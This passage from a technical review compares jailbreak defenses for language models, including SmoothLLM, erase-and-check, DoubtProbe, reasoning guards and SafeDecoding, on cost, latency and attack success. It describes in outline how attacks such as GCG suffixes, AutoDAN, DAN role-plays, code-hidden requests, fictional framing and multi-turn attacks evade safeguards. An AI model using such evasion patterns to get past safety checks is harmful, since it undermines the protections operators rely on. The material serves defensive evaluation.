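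The difference was smaller when PAIR and AutoDAN attacked the defended model directly. PAIR succeeded 34% of the time against this version, compared with 48% against SmoothLLM, and AutoDAN succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 56%.

Voting over ten paraphrases stopped barely more attacks than using one. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-3.5 wrote the single paraphrase and Vicuna wrote the ten, and each result rests on only 50 harmful requests. Still, the improvement in the last row seems to come mostly from the choice of rewriting rather than the vote. One well-chosen rewrite without a vote might keep much of the protection for about a tenth of the computation, but the table doesn't include that test.

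Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks in this test but scored poorly on ordinary prompts because it blocked so many of them. With Vicuna as its own filter, it rejected 17.5% and 20.4% of harmless prompts in the two sets. With Llama 2, it rejected 25.2% and 27.3%, although Kumar and colleagues had found a rate below 3% for suffix checks with Llama 2. They used short requests for general knowledge as harmless prompts, such as how solar energy works, and instructed the filter to label anything unclear as not harmful.

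### Calls, tokens and waiting time

The next table applies the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer to all four methods, at the same reading and writing speeds. It assumes that the main model performs every step and has enough spare capacity to run parallel calls as a batch. Filter and rewriting instructions take 50 tokens, a verdict takes 5, and a rewritten prompt is as long as the original. The figures exclude the judging of answers.

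| Defense | Calls | Tokens read and written per call | Extra tokens | Extra response time | First text visible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 10 | 200 and 400 | 5,400 (900%) | 0.18 s | 8.2 s |
| Erase-and-check, 20-token suffixes | 21, then the answer | 230–250 and 5 | 5,145 (858%) | 0.60 s | 0.62 s |
| RA-LLM, 20 trials | 20, plus the answer | 140 and 10 | 3,000 (500%) | 0.28 s | 0.50 s |
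| Semantic smoothing, 10 copies | 20 | 250 and 200, then 200 and 400 | 9,900 (1,650%) | 4.43 s | 12.45 s |

Semantic smoothing is the only one of the four that adds seconds even with unlimited parallel capacity, because the model can't start answering until it has rewritten the prompt. Shorter rewrites, such as summaries, would reduce this delay.

RA-LLM makes twice as many copies as SmoothLLM but uses far fewer tokens, because each trial generates at most ten tokens of reply. It can also show text much earlier, after half a second, if the software starts the real answer alongside the trials and releases it when they finish.

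Erase-and-check could take less computation than the table suggests. Each shortened version is the beginning of the full prompt, so a model that processes text from left to right can reuse the KV cache for all 21 checks if the instructions come before the prompt. It would then process a few hundred tokens instead of 5,040. This doesn't work with DistilBERT because it processes text in both directions, so removing the last token changes the results for all the others.

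## Experiments on multi-step pipelines and reasoning guards

Altered copies of a prompt can run as a batch, but some calls in a multi-step pipeline must wait for the output of earlier ones, even with extra hardware.

### Two calls in a row

The shortest pipeline paraphrases the prompt and then answers the paraphrase. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this pipeline with GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. On Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without a suffix. Alpaca hardly benefited because it complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing removes the suffix but usually keeps the request, so the main model still has to refuse it.

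In the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer, writing a 200-token paraphrase takes 4 seconds, so the response time rises from 8.02 to about 12.05 seconds. Jain and colleagues limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which would halve this delay but could lose details from longer prompts. In their tests, paraphrasing lowered answer quality by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. They suspect part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a request instead of paraphrasing it.

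An attacker who knows the paraphraser's weights may be able to get an adversarial suffix through it. The researchers found a prompt that made Llama 2, used as the paraphraser, reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

Intention Analysis keeps the original prompt but has the model state the user's intention before answering. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) use two calls to the same model. The first prompts the model to identify the essential intention of the request, with attention to safety, ethics and law. The second continues the conversation and prompts the model to give an answer that follows its safety policy. Because the second call begins with the text of the first, it can reuse the KV cache. The researchers left the policy out of the prompt because including it required much more computation and improved the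 results very little.

The table shows results without and with the defense for four of the eight models. The attacks included handwritten role-plays, nested fiction, GCG and, for all but the largest model, AutoDAN. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over a reference model's on everyday instructions.

| Model | Attack success rate | Time per prompt | Answers preferred |
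|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% → 2.9% | 10.2 → 17.3 s | 66.2% → 63.8% |
| Llama 2-7B | 23.5% → 0.03% | 16.0 → 19.5 s | 57.5% → 57.6% |
| Llama 3-8B | 13.8% → 0.06% | 7.4 → 10.6 s | 78.8% → 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% → 3.7% | 168 → 198 s | 86.4% → 78.6% |

The defense added 18% to 70% to the response time across all eight models. A one-sentence statement of intention would add less than 10% in the running example, so the models probably wrote more than one sentence. Llama 3 and DeepSeek lost 8 to 9 points on everyday instructions, although Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't compromise helpfulness.

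The model could avoid the second call by stating the intention and answering in a single call. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that Intention Analysis did poorly on complex jailbreaks such as AutoDAN's. In one failure of the single-call version, the user's text included an instruction to disregard all earlier instructions, including the request to analyze the intention.

### DoubtProbe

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a longer pipeline in *DoubtProbe*. It relies on the observation that many jailbreaks scatter a harmful request across code, lists or odd formatting, and that a summary of such a prompt tends to lose some of the pieces. The defense makes four calls:

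1. The structurer summarizes the prompt as a list of its parts, such as text, code and constraints.
2. The reconstructor rewrites the request from this summary, without seeing the original.
3. The comparator checks whether the rewritten request has lost important details.
4. The semantic auditor judges whether the original request is harmful and whether the rewritten one hides a harmful goal.

If either of the last two steps finds a problem, the user gets a refusal. In one test, the attack hid its goal in three blocks of code. The reconstructed request was only for help completing some code, and the comparator blocked the prompt because of the missing detail.

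The main model writes its answer while these calls run, and the software holds the answer back. The paper describes the structural checks and the semantic audit as parallel, but its prompts give the auditor the reconstructed request. The auditor must therefore wait for the first two calls, but can then run at the same time as the comparator. Either way, the verdict takes at least three calls in a row.

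For a rough estimate in the running example, suppose each call has 200 tokens of instructions, the summary has 150 tokens, the reconstruction 100 and each verdict 50. The verdict then arrives after about 6.1 seconds, before the answer is complete, so the response time stays at 8.02 seconds. The four calls process 2,250 tokens, 375% more than without a defense. If the answer were short, the user would have to wait for the checks.

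Yin and colleagues measured a 5% increase in response time with Qwen2.5-72B, which fits this estimate. They ran one request at a time and pooled harmless and harmful prompts. On a busy server, the four calls to a 72-billion-parameter model would take computing time from other users' requests. The published algorithm also withholds the answer until it is complete, although an operator could start showing text as soon as the verdict arrives.

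The next table shows what each stage contributes. The average covers nine sets of attacks. "Code" refers to prompts that hide the request in a Python data structure, and DAN prompts are role-plays that tell the model it can "do anything now".

| Version | Checking calls | Average ASR | PAIR | Code | DAN | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 23.7% | 45.1% | 96.9% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
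| Auditor only | 1 | 6.0% | 4.9% | 34.6% | 32.6% | 1.3% |
| Structural checks only | 3 | 10.8% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 42.3% | 1.6% |
| Comparator also judges harm | 3 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 32.1% | 2.3% |
| All four calls | 4 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 0.2% | 24.9% | 1.9% |

The auditor alone lowers the average attack success rate by almost 18 points and would add about 75% to the token count in the example. The three structural calls lower the average by less than 3 more points and account for most of the remaining 300% increase in tokens. They are worth that much computation only to an operator who expects attacks hidden in code, for which they reduce the success rate from 34.6% to 0.2%.

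The structural calls stop almost no DAN prompts by themselves, contrary to what the design suggests, but they do help the full system stop more of them. Combining the blocks from both branches could have lowered the attack success rate only to about 32%, yet the full system lowered it to 24.9%. Another reason to make the auditor wait for the reconstruction is that it probably judges better when it can compare it with the original.

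Fluent jailbreaks can pass every stage. A request for a thriller scene about illegally disposing of sensitive materials survived the reconstruction intact, and the auditor accepted the fictional framing. When attackers could test prompts against the defended system and revise them, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time and a version of AutoDAN 22%. The harmless test sets consist mostly of short instructions. The false positive rate could be higher for programmers who paste in long code, because a summary may also lose details of the code.

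### Capability-Routed Guard

DoubtProbe uses the same large model for every check, whereas *Capability-Routed Guard* uses a smaller model and can stop a request before the main model starts. Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) designed the guard for closed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash does the checking for Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o4-mini.

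The first call separates what the user wants from the surrounding role-play, false authority and supplied reasoning. The second gives the request a risk score from 0 to 5. The software refuses high-risk requests and passes the rest to the main model, often after cleaning them up. For intermediate-risk requests, it also limits the main model's hidden reasoning, for example to 1,024 tokens with Gemini.

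After the main model answers, a stage called TraceCheck compares the answer and any visible reasoning with the task identified at the start. If the main model or its provider refused a request that the checker classifies as harmless, a fallback model writes a short answer instead.

A blocked prompt therefore needs two calls to the small model and none to the large one. A harmless prompt normally needs four calls in a row, three to the small model and one to the large one, and a fifth if the fallback runs. The user can't safely see any text until TraceCheck has finished.

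On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defense reduced the success rate of CoT-Hijacking, which hides a harmful request in harmless-looking reasoning, from 100% to 12%. Four other attacks on reasoning models succeeded 57% to 100% of the time without the defense and at most 4% of the time with it. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 11.4% to 12.0% with Gemini and from 4.8% to 8.8% with o4-mini.

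Removing TraceCheck raised CoT-Hijacking's success rate from 12% to 26%. The other stages matter more for harmless users. Replacing the structured analysis with an ordinary prompt filter raised refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 28.4%, and removing the fallback nearly doubled them. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker reduced refusals to 3.2%, well below the rate without a defense, because the fallback can answer requests that the main model refuses. However, this gives up the savings from running the checks on a small model.

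Liu and colleagues report that the defense took about as long as two rival methods and much less time than two others. They timed only attacks that the defense stopped, many of which never reached the main model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long the defense takes on harmless requests, which follow a longer route.

Another experiment tested an attacker who knew the checker's instructions. Fewer prompts were blocked at the start, but TraceCheck caught the additional harmful answers and the overall success rate stayed the same. The attack still increased the defense's computation, because the main model had to answer more prompts before TraceCheck rejected the answers.

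### Guards that write out their reasoning

Many guard models output only a label, but a reasoning guard first writes an argument, one token at a time. ARBITER, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, writes the best case that a prompt is safe (budget of 24 tokens), the best case that it is unsafe (24 tokens), and a comparison of the two (40 tokens). It then gives a verdict and, if the prompt is unsafe, lists the phrases that make it harmful.

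On an H100, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a guard without reasoning, so even short arguments made it ten times slower. The same team's later measurements give the 0.664-second figure for batches of 50 prompts, as the total time divided by 50. A user would wait much longer, because the whole batch takes about 33 seconds and a single prompt processed alone takes 9.82 seconds.

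It is uncertain how much accuracy ARBITER gains from the time it spends reasoning. Its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 0.2 to 6.3 points higher than that of the guard without reasoning in eight of nine combinations of training and test data. But ARBITER also used a training method that gives more weight to the final verdict. With ordinary training, the same form of reasoning lowered the score in eight of the nine combinations. The verdict-weighted training may account for much of the improvement, but the researchers didn't test it without reasoning.

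In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested how much reasoning a guard needs. They trained guards from Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The full versions of this reasoning averaged about 300 tokens, and the one-sentence versions averaged 15. According to the ARBITER paper, unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to the guard's latency and one sentence added 34.9%, on eight A100s with a server that batched requests. The full versions had about twenty times as many tokens but added only about five times as much latency. Batching and fixed costs probably explain much of the gap.

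The table gives F1 scores on a 100-point scale. Custom policies are rules, such as a ban on tax advice, that the guard receives only when it checks a prompt.

| Guard | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 84.7 | 85.5 |
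| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the standard tests, reasoning twenty times as long scored no higher than a single sentence of reasoning. A guard trained to work both with and without reasoning did equally well with reasoning switched off, so an operator can get the benefit of reasoning during training and avoid the delay when checking prompts. Full reasoning was more useful for unfamiliar policies, where it scored 2.4 points higher than one sentence.

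### Reasoning without writing

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, which keeps ARBITER's three-part argument but doesn't normally write it out. LR-GUARD appends 32 special tokens to the prompt: 8 for the safe case, 8 for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. These tokens don't stand for words, and training adjusts their numerical representations so that the model's internal states at those positions resemble the ones ARBITER has when it writes each part. Because the tokens are part of the input, the model processes all 32 in parallel during prefill and then writes the verdict.

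If someone wants to see the argument, a second LoRA adapter generates it from the stored KV cache. The researchers timed both guards on one H100.

| Guard and output | One prompt at a time | Batches of 50, time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, reasoning and full verdict | 9.82 s | 0.664 s |
| LR-GUARD, "safe" or "unsafe" only | 0.070 s | 0.025 s |
| LR-GUARD, full verdict with phrases | 0.505 s | 0.061 s |
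| LR-GUARD, full verdict and written reasoning | 2.80 s | 0.145 s |

LR-GUARD produced the full verdict 19 times as fast as ARBITER with one prompt and 11 times as fast in batches. Leaving out the written reasoning explains only part of this gap, since LR-GUARD was still 3.5 times as fast as ARBITER when it wrote the reasoning too. Part of the gap may come from the software, or from writing the three parts in parallel. A fairer comparison is between LR-GUARD with and without the written reasoning. Leaving it out made LR-GUARD 5.5 times as fast with one prompt and 2.4 times as fast in batches.

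LR-GUARD lost little accuracy. Its F1 score was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and at most 1.4 points lower in the other three. On a separate set of jailbreaks, it missed fewer attacks than ARBITER (3.3% compared with 3.9%) but flagged more harmless prompts (9.1% compared with 7.6%).

The reasoning written on demand is less dependable than the verdict. One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with ARBITER's originals and found that all three parts kept their meaning in 72% of them. In 15%, the conclusion of the reconstructed argument didn't match LR-GUARD's own verdict, so a reviewer who reads the argument to learn why LR-GUARD blocked a prompt would sometimes find a case for allowing it.

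An operator can get the short verdict for every prompt and request the explanation only for prompts the guard flags. If the guard flags 5% of prompts, the average time per prompt is 0.070 + 0.05 × 2.73 = 0.21 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds if it writes an explanation every time. Users don't have to wait for the explanation, because the software can act on the verdict after 0.07 seconds.

### When early exit lowers the average

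LR-GUARD's short verdict lets most traffic skip the expensive step, as a cascade does. Capability-Routed Guard has the opposite arrangement, since its early exit is for prompts it considers dangerous. Suppose each call to the small model takes 1 second and the main model takes 20. A blocked prompt then takes 2 seconds and a harmless one 23. If the first two calls block a share b of all prompts, the average time is:

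2b + 23 × (1 − b) seconds

The average time is 22.8 seconds, almost the worst case, when the pipeline blocks 1% of prompts, and 12.5 seconds when it blocks half. The pipeline must block more than about 14% of prompts to bring the average below the undefended 20 seconds. Few services are likely to receive that many attacks, so early blocking mainly saves computation during an attack and leaves most users with the full delay.

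The published version of DoubtProbe has no early exit because it waits for both verdicts. An operator could run the auditor on every prompt and the structural calls only on prompts that contain code. If one prompt in ten contains code, the average extra tokens in the running example fall from 375% to about 103%. Yin and colleagues didn't test this version. It would probably protect less well against DAN prompts, which usually contain no code, and attackers could avoid the structural checks by disguising their code as ordinary text.

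## Comparisons by one team on the same machines

Most of the figures so far come from papers that each tested one or two defenses, using different hardware and different attacks. Five studies each ran several defenses on the same models and prompts, which removes some of those differences. Their results agree that perplexity filters are fast and stop little besides gibberish suffixes, but differ on whether SmoothLLM helps at all and how long some guard models take.

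### SafeDecoding and the time per token

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, compared seven defenses on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B. Their own defense changes how the model chooses the first two tokens of its answer. Even when a jailbreak works, the opening words of a refusal usually remain among the model's likelier choices, so a push can bring them to the top. The push comes from a copy of the model that the researchers fine-tuned on at most 72 refusals. The software takes tokens that both models rank highly and gives each a new score:

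new score = p + 3 × (q − p)

Here p is the original model's probability for the token and q is the copy's. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 60% and "I" 20%, while the copy gives them 50% and 30%. The new scores are 0.3 for "Sure" and 0.5 for "I", so the answer now probably begins with "I" and continues as a refusal. From the third token on, the original model generates the text alone.

The copy reads the prompt and writes two tokens. In the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer, that adds 34% to the token count but only about 0.06 seconds, or less than 1%, to the response time.

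Defenses also change the length of answers. A defense that causes more refusals would look fast if researchers compared whole response times, because refusals are short. Xu and colleagues therefore used the average token generation time ratio (ATGR):

ATGR = average time per generated token with the defense / average time per generated token without it

They timed 20 harmless instructions and ten prompts from each of six attacks. The table also shows the average success rate of the six attacks and the quality of ordinary answers on MT-Bench, a test scored from 1 to 10. Self-Reminder adds sentences telling the model to behave responsibly, in-context demonstration adds an example of a refusal, and retokenization splits words into smaller tokens.

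| Defense | ATGR, Vicuna | ATGR, Llama 2 | ASR, Vicuna | ASR, Llama 2 | Quality, Vicuna | Quality, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 10% | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.88 | 0.88 | 67% | 5% | – | – |
| Self-Reminder | 1.01 | 1.01 | 57% | 3% | – | – |
| In-context demonstration | 1.01 | 1.01 | 65% | 0% | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Retokenization | 1.04 | 1.03 | 70% | 13% | – | – |
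| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 | 4% | 1% | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Self-examination | 1.18 | 1.45 | 24% | 2% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.80 | 2.15 | 51% | 6% | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The perplexity filter's ratio of 0.88 seems to come from the share of GCG prompts in the sample. The filter can't make a model write faster, but it stopped the GCG prompts and let the other five attacks through. If the ten GCG prompts took almost no time and the remaining 70 prompts took as long as before, the ratio would be 70/80, or 0.875, which matches the published figure for both models. On a service that receives no GCG prompts, the ratio would be slightly above 1.

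Self-examination has the opposite problem because when it blocks an answer, the model has already written the whole text but the user receives only a one-sentence refusal. Dividing the total time by the refusal's few tokens would give a very high ratio, so Xu and colleagues switched off the output filter for the timing and counted the tokens of the original answer. The check also adds more time per token when answers are short, which may be why the ratio is higher on Llama 2, a model that refuses most of these attacks without a defense. ATGR leaves out the wait for the first word, which is the main inconvenience of any check on a finished answer.

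The researchers excluded defenses with an ATGR of 2 or more, although they kept paraphrasing, which had an ATGR of 2.15 on Llama 2. The comparison therefore has no figures for SmoothLLM or RA-LLM and can't show whether a slower defense would have protected better than SafeDecoding.

The success rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which can count harmless answers as successes. With retokenization, the measured success rate of DeepInception, an attack that nests fictional stories, rose from 10% to 40% on Llama 2. But GPT-4 gave those answers an average harm score of 1.16, on a scale where 1 means no harm. Most of the extra successes were probably confused answers that contained no refusal phrase.

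SafeDecoding depends on refusals that the model has learned. On Dolphin, a model without safety training, PAIR still succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception every time. In 31 of 250 answers, the model began with a refusal and then complied.

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize SafeDecoding for needing hand-tuned settings and for unstable results across models. Their method does not need SafeDecoding's second model. It forces each answer to begin with a token that the model uses to start refusals, which for Llama 2 is "I". Harmless answers must begin the same way, so the researchers force only one token. They report a negligible effect on response time.

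### Thirteen defenses against nine attacks

The *SoK* survey by Wang and colleagues covers more kinds of defense, including SmoothLLM. The team tested 13 versions of nine defenses against nine attacks on H800 GPUs, mainly with Llama-3-8B. The attacks included jailbreaks from the internet, GCG, AutoDAN, TAP, requests in Bengali, and two attacks that spread a request over several turns. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

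The survey measures cost by extra delay and extra memory, as defined in the first section. Wang and colleagues publish almost no delays in seconds, though they write that most defenses added no more than about half a second. Their chart scores each defense's speed from 0 (slowest) to 1 (fastest) on harmless prompts that sound toxic, and it scores false positives the same way. The table's last column converts the false-positive scores into rough percentages, using the exact or approximate rates that the text gives for three of the defenses.

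GuardReasoner and WildGuard are both guard models, but only GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning. GradSafe and Gradient Cuff check the main model's gradients for signs of an attack.

| Defense | ASR, Llama-3-8B | ASR, Vicuna-13B | Delay score (1 = fastest) | False positives, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 57.0% | 0.97 | 0–3% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 0.99 | 2–5% |
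| Llama Guard, prompt | 22.7% | 50.6% | 1.00 | 5–8% |
| Llama Guard, answer | 22.5% | 50.3% | 0.95 | 1–4% |
| WildGuard, prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% | 0.88 | 12–13% |
| WildGuard, answer | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.74 | 2–5% |
| SelfDefend, direct question | 16.0% | 24.0% | 0.98 | 22% |
| SelfDefend, intent question | 15.0% | 19.9% | 0.97 | 9–11% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 0.82 | 11–13% |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% | 0.87 | 3–6% |
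| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 0.24 | 10–12% |
| GuardReasoner, prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 0.18 | 10–12% |
| GuardReasoner, answer | 14.1% | 19.2% | 0.00 | 2–5% |

The order of the delays mostly matches the token counts. Filters and small classifiers add almost no delay. SelfDefend is nearly as fast because its check runs while the main model writes. SmoothLLM takes longer, and GuardReasoner takes longest because it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. GuardReasoner also has the lowest success rate on both models.

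Wang and colleagues single out GuardReasoner's prompt check as particularly slow, but in their chart the answer check is slowest. The chart is more likely to be right, since the team also found that the same guard consistently adds more delay after the answer than before it.

SmoothLLM raised the average attack success rate on Llama-3 to 30.3%, but the whole increase comes from ActorAttack, one of the two multi-turn attacks. ActorAttack's success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%, while the average over the other eight attacks was 23.8% without SmoothLLM and 23.0% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM works mainly against adversarial suffixes, which would explain a lack of protection but not a fourfold increase. On both models, ActorAttack's success rate exactly equals the share of attacks that passed SmoothLLM's own check. For most other attacks, the success rate is lower than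 that share because some answers that pass are harmless. The team may have scored ActorAttack with SmoothLLM differently, so the 30.3% average is weak evidence that SmoothLLM makes Llama-3 less safe.

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM did help. It cut GCG's success rate from 89% to 14%, although the perplexity filter cut it to 3%.

X-Teaming, the other multi-turn attack, adapts to the model's replies. It succeeded 91% of the time against undefended Llama-3. Gradient Cuff reduced this to 64%, and every other defense left it at 85% or higher.

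### The equal-weight score

Wang and colleagues also rank the defenses by the average of five scores between 0 and 1. Two scores measure protection: the attack success rate and the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that the defense itself lets through. The other three measure delay, memory and false positives. Prompt Guard comes first with 0.83, and GuardReasoner's prompt check comes last with 0.51, although it has the lowest attack success rate.

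Llama Guard's answer check comes second, even though it lowers the average success rate on Llama-3 by only about one percentage point. This is partly because the team's published pass rate for defenses that check answers is identical to the attack success rate, so attacks that Llama-3 refused by itself count as stopped by the guard. For six of the same attacks, *SelfGrader* counts everything the same guard let through and reports a pass rate of 98% instead of about 22%.

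The formula also gives credit to a defense that does nothing. An undefended model would score about 0.39 for the attack success rate, 0 for the pass rate, and 1 for each of the other three measures. Its average of 0.68 would rank seventh out of fourteen, ahead of both versions of GuardReasoner.

Each score also depends on the best and worst defenses in the test. SmoothLLM's 30.3% sets the bottom of the scale for attack success. Without SmoothLLM, Llama Guard's answer check would score about 0.13 on that measure instead of 0.46, even though it would work just as well.

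An operator would learn more by setting limits first. Suppose false positives must stay at or below about 5% and GuardReasoner is too slow. The most robust remaining choice on Llama-3 is WildGuard's answer check, at 15.8%. Prompt Guard is close behind at 16.3%, needs far less memory and doesn't hold back the answer. On Vicuna, WildGuard has a clearer advantage, at 22.5% compared with 34.3% for Prompt Guard.

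### SecurityLingua

Intention Analysis, described in the previous section, has the model write out what the user wants before it answers. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) extracts a similar statement from the prompt without generating any text. A small model labels each word of the prompt "preserve" or "discard" in one pass, and the preserved words form a short version of the request. In the paper's example, a long role-play set in a detective novel shrinks to the one line that asks for an illegal plan. The software adds this short version to the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the main model) and leaves the user's prompt unchanged.

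SecurityLingua lets the main model decide whether to refuse, giving it both the original prompt and the summary. A poor summary of a harmless prompt therefore won't necessarily lead to a refusal.

Li and colleagues trained the labeling model on about 221,000 prompts and tested the defense on Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four attacks from JailbreakBench. One attack, which combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search, succeeded 78% to 93% of the time without a defense. That is far more often than the other three, so the table gives the average success rate with and without this attack. For the last two columns, the team asked GPT-4 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

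| Defense | Extra tokens | Extra time, one call at a time | Extra time, batched | ASR, four attacks | ASR without random search | Accuracy | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 18% | 69.7% | – |
| Perplexity filter | – | – | – | 21% | 5% | 69.5% | 8.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 4,260 | 2.0 s | 0.50 s | 7% | 3% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Erase-and-check | About 9,000 | 4.2 s | 0.88 s | 4% | 1% | 69.3% | 3.8% |
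| Intention Analysis | – | – | – | 10% | 3% | 71.1% | 0% |
| SecurityLingua | 32 | 0.025 s | – | 1% | 0.3% | 72.0% | 0% |

SecurityLingua lengthened the prompt by about 11% and took one-twentieth as long as batched SmoothLLM. Li and colleagues report that Intention Analysis used far fewer tokens than SmoothLLM or erase-and-check but was much slower than SecurityLingua, because the model has to write the intention token by token.

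The team measured all times on one A100. SmoothLLM's two seconds looks low for ordinary use, because it leaves only 0.2 seconds for each of ten answers generated one after another. Llama 2-7B, the only one of the three models that the team could run on its own GPU, can write at most about 29 tokens in that time, by the memory limit worked out in the first section, so the answers must have been very short. With answers of several hundred tokens, SmoothLLM would take many times longer without batching, but SecurityLingua would still take 25 milliseconds because its labeling model reads only the prompt.

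SmoothLLM's 12-point loss of accuracy is consistent with the losses that Robey and colleagues and Ji and colleagues measured. SecurityLingua's small gain comes mostly from one set of arithmetic problems, where GPT-4's score rose from 50.5% to 57.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that a clear statement of the task helps the model. Their finding of zero refusals is limited evidence about wrongful refusals, because exam questions don't resemble dangerous requests. A better test would use harmless prompts that sound toxic, as the *SoK* survey did.

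SecurityLingua also did better than a classifier that the team trained to detect and block jailbreaks. The classifier let about 5% of the attacks succeed and refused 2.1% of the exam questions. However, the attacks were designed to fool the main model, so the results don't show how well the labeling model would withstand an attacker who tried to make it discard the harmful words.

### SelfGrader's timings beside the survey's

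*SelfGrader* tests many of the same defenses as the survey on the same model, Llama-3-8B, using six of the survey's nine attacks, so the two studies' results can be checked against each other, which is rare. The table compares average success rates over those six attacks. It also gives the extra seconds each defense took on RTX A6000 GPUs, where the undefended model took 0.86 seconds to answer.

| Defense | ASR, *SoK* survey | ASR, *SelfGrader* | Extra time, *SelfGrader* | Delay score, survey (1 = fastest) |
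|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.20 s | 0.97 |
| Llama Guard, prompt | 9.1% | 9.2% | 0.71 s | 1.00 |
| SelfGrader | – | 0.1% | 0.77 s | – |
| SelfDefend, direct question | 5.0% | 6.3% | 1.73 s | 0.98 |
| WildGuard, prompt | 5.0% | 6.3% | 4.77 s | 0.88 |
| SelfDefend, intent question | 4.3% | 4.5% | 5.35 s | 0.97 |
| Prompt Guard | 6.5% | 2.7% | 10.28 s | 0.99 |
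| GuardReasoner, prompt | 4.2% | 4.5% | 11.90 s | 0.18 |
| GuardReasoner, answer | 3.7% | 4.8% | 13.14 s | 0.00 |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.3% | 2.4% | 39.76 s | 0.24 |

The success rates agree to within two percentage points, except for Prompt Guard. In the survey, Prompt Guard let through 99.5% of ActorAttack's conversations, but the *SelfGrader* team found that it blocked all of them. The teams may have given the classifier the conversations in different forms, but neither team explains the result.

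The times agree much less closely. Prompt Guard is among the fastest defenses in the survey, but it took 10.28 seconds in the *SelfGrader* tests, over a hundred times as long as Meta's figure of 92 milliseconds for a full 512-token input. A classifier with 86 million parameters that generates no text can't need ten seconds of computation on a modern GPU, so the measurement probably includes something else, such as loading the model.

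SelfDefend's times probably differ for another reason. The survey measured how much longer the user waited for the complete answer, and most of SelfDefend's check finishes before that answer is complete. *SelfGrader* treats each defense as a step that runs before the main model and reports how long that step takes. Both figures can be correct, but only the survey's figure describes SelfDefend as its designers intended it to run.

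Memory figures conflict too. GuardReasoner uses the most memory in the survey, but in the *SelfGrader* tests it used 15 gigabytes, less than Llama Guard's 22 and GradSafe's 51. Serving software often reserves a large block of GPU memory in advance, so peak usage can depend more on a software setting than on the size of the model.

QGuard, which asks a model a series of yes-or-no safety questions, stopped every attack and took 3.91 seconds per prompt, but it also blocked nearly every harmless prompt. A comparison therefore needs to include false positives as well as time and attack success.

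### Six defenses against fluent jailbreaks

These four comparisons all included attacks with suffixes found by search. Pratap and colleagues used no such attacks in their August 2026 audit of six defenses, which the section on perplexity filters partly covers. For each defense, they identified the assumption it depends on, predicted the results if that assumption failed, and tested the prediction with fluent jailbreaks on six open models.

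SmoothLLM and erase-and-check rely on the attack being a separate addition to a harmful request, which SmoothLLM can break with small changes and erase-and-check can delete. A fluent jailbreak may have no separate part. Erase-and-check gave the same average success rate whether it removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

Semantic smoothing depends on a rewrite removing the attack from a prompt while keeping its meaning. So does self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in. If the attack lies in the prompt's meaning, a faithful rewrite keeps the attack too.

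Perplexity filters depend on attacks containing unusual text. The sixth defense, a monitor that scores a conversation turn by turn, depends on attacks looking increasingly harmful as they proceed. The researchers tested the monitor separately, on attacks that split a request into innocent-looking turns. It missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks and raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations that ended without a jailbreak.

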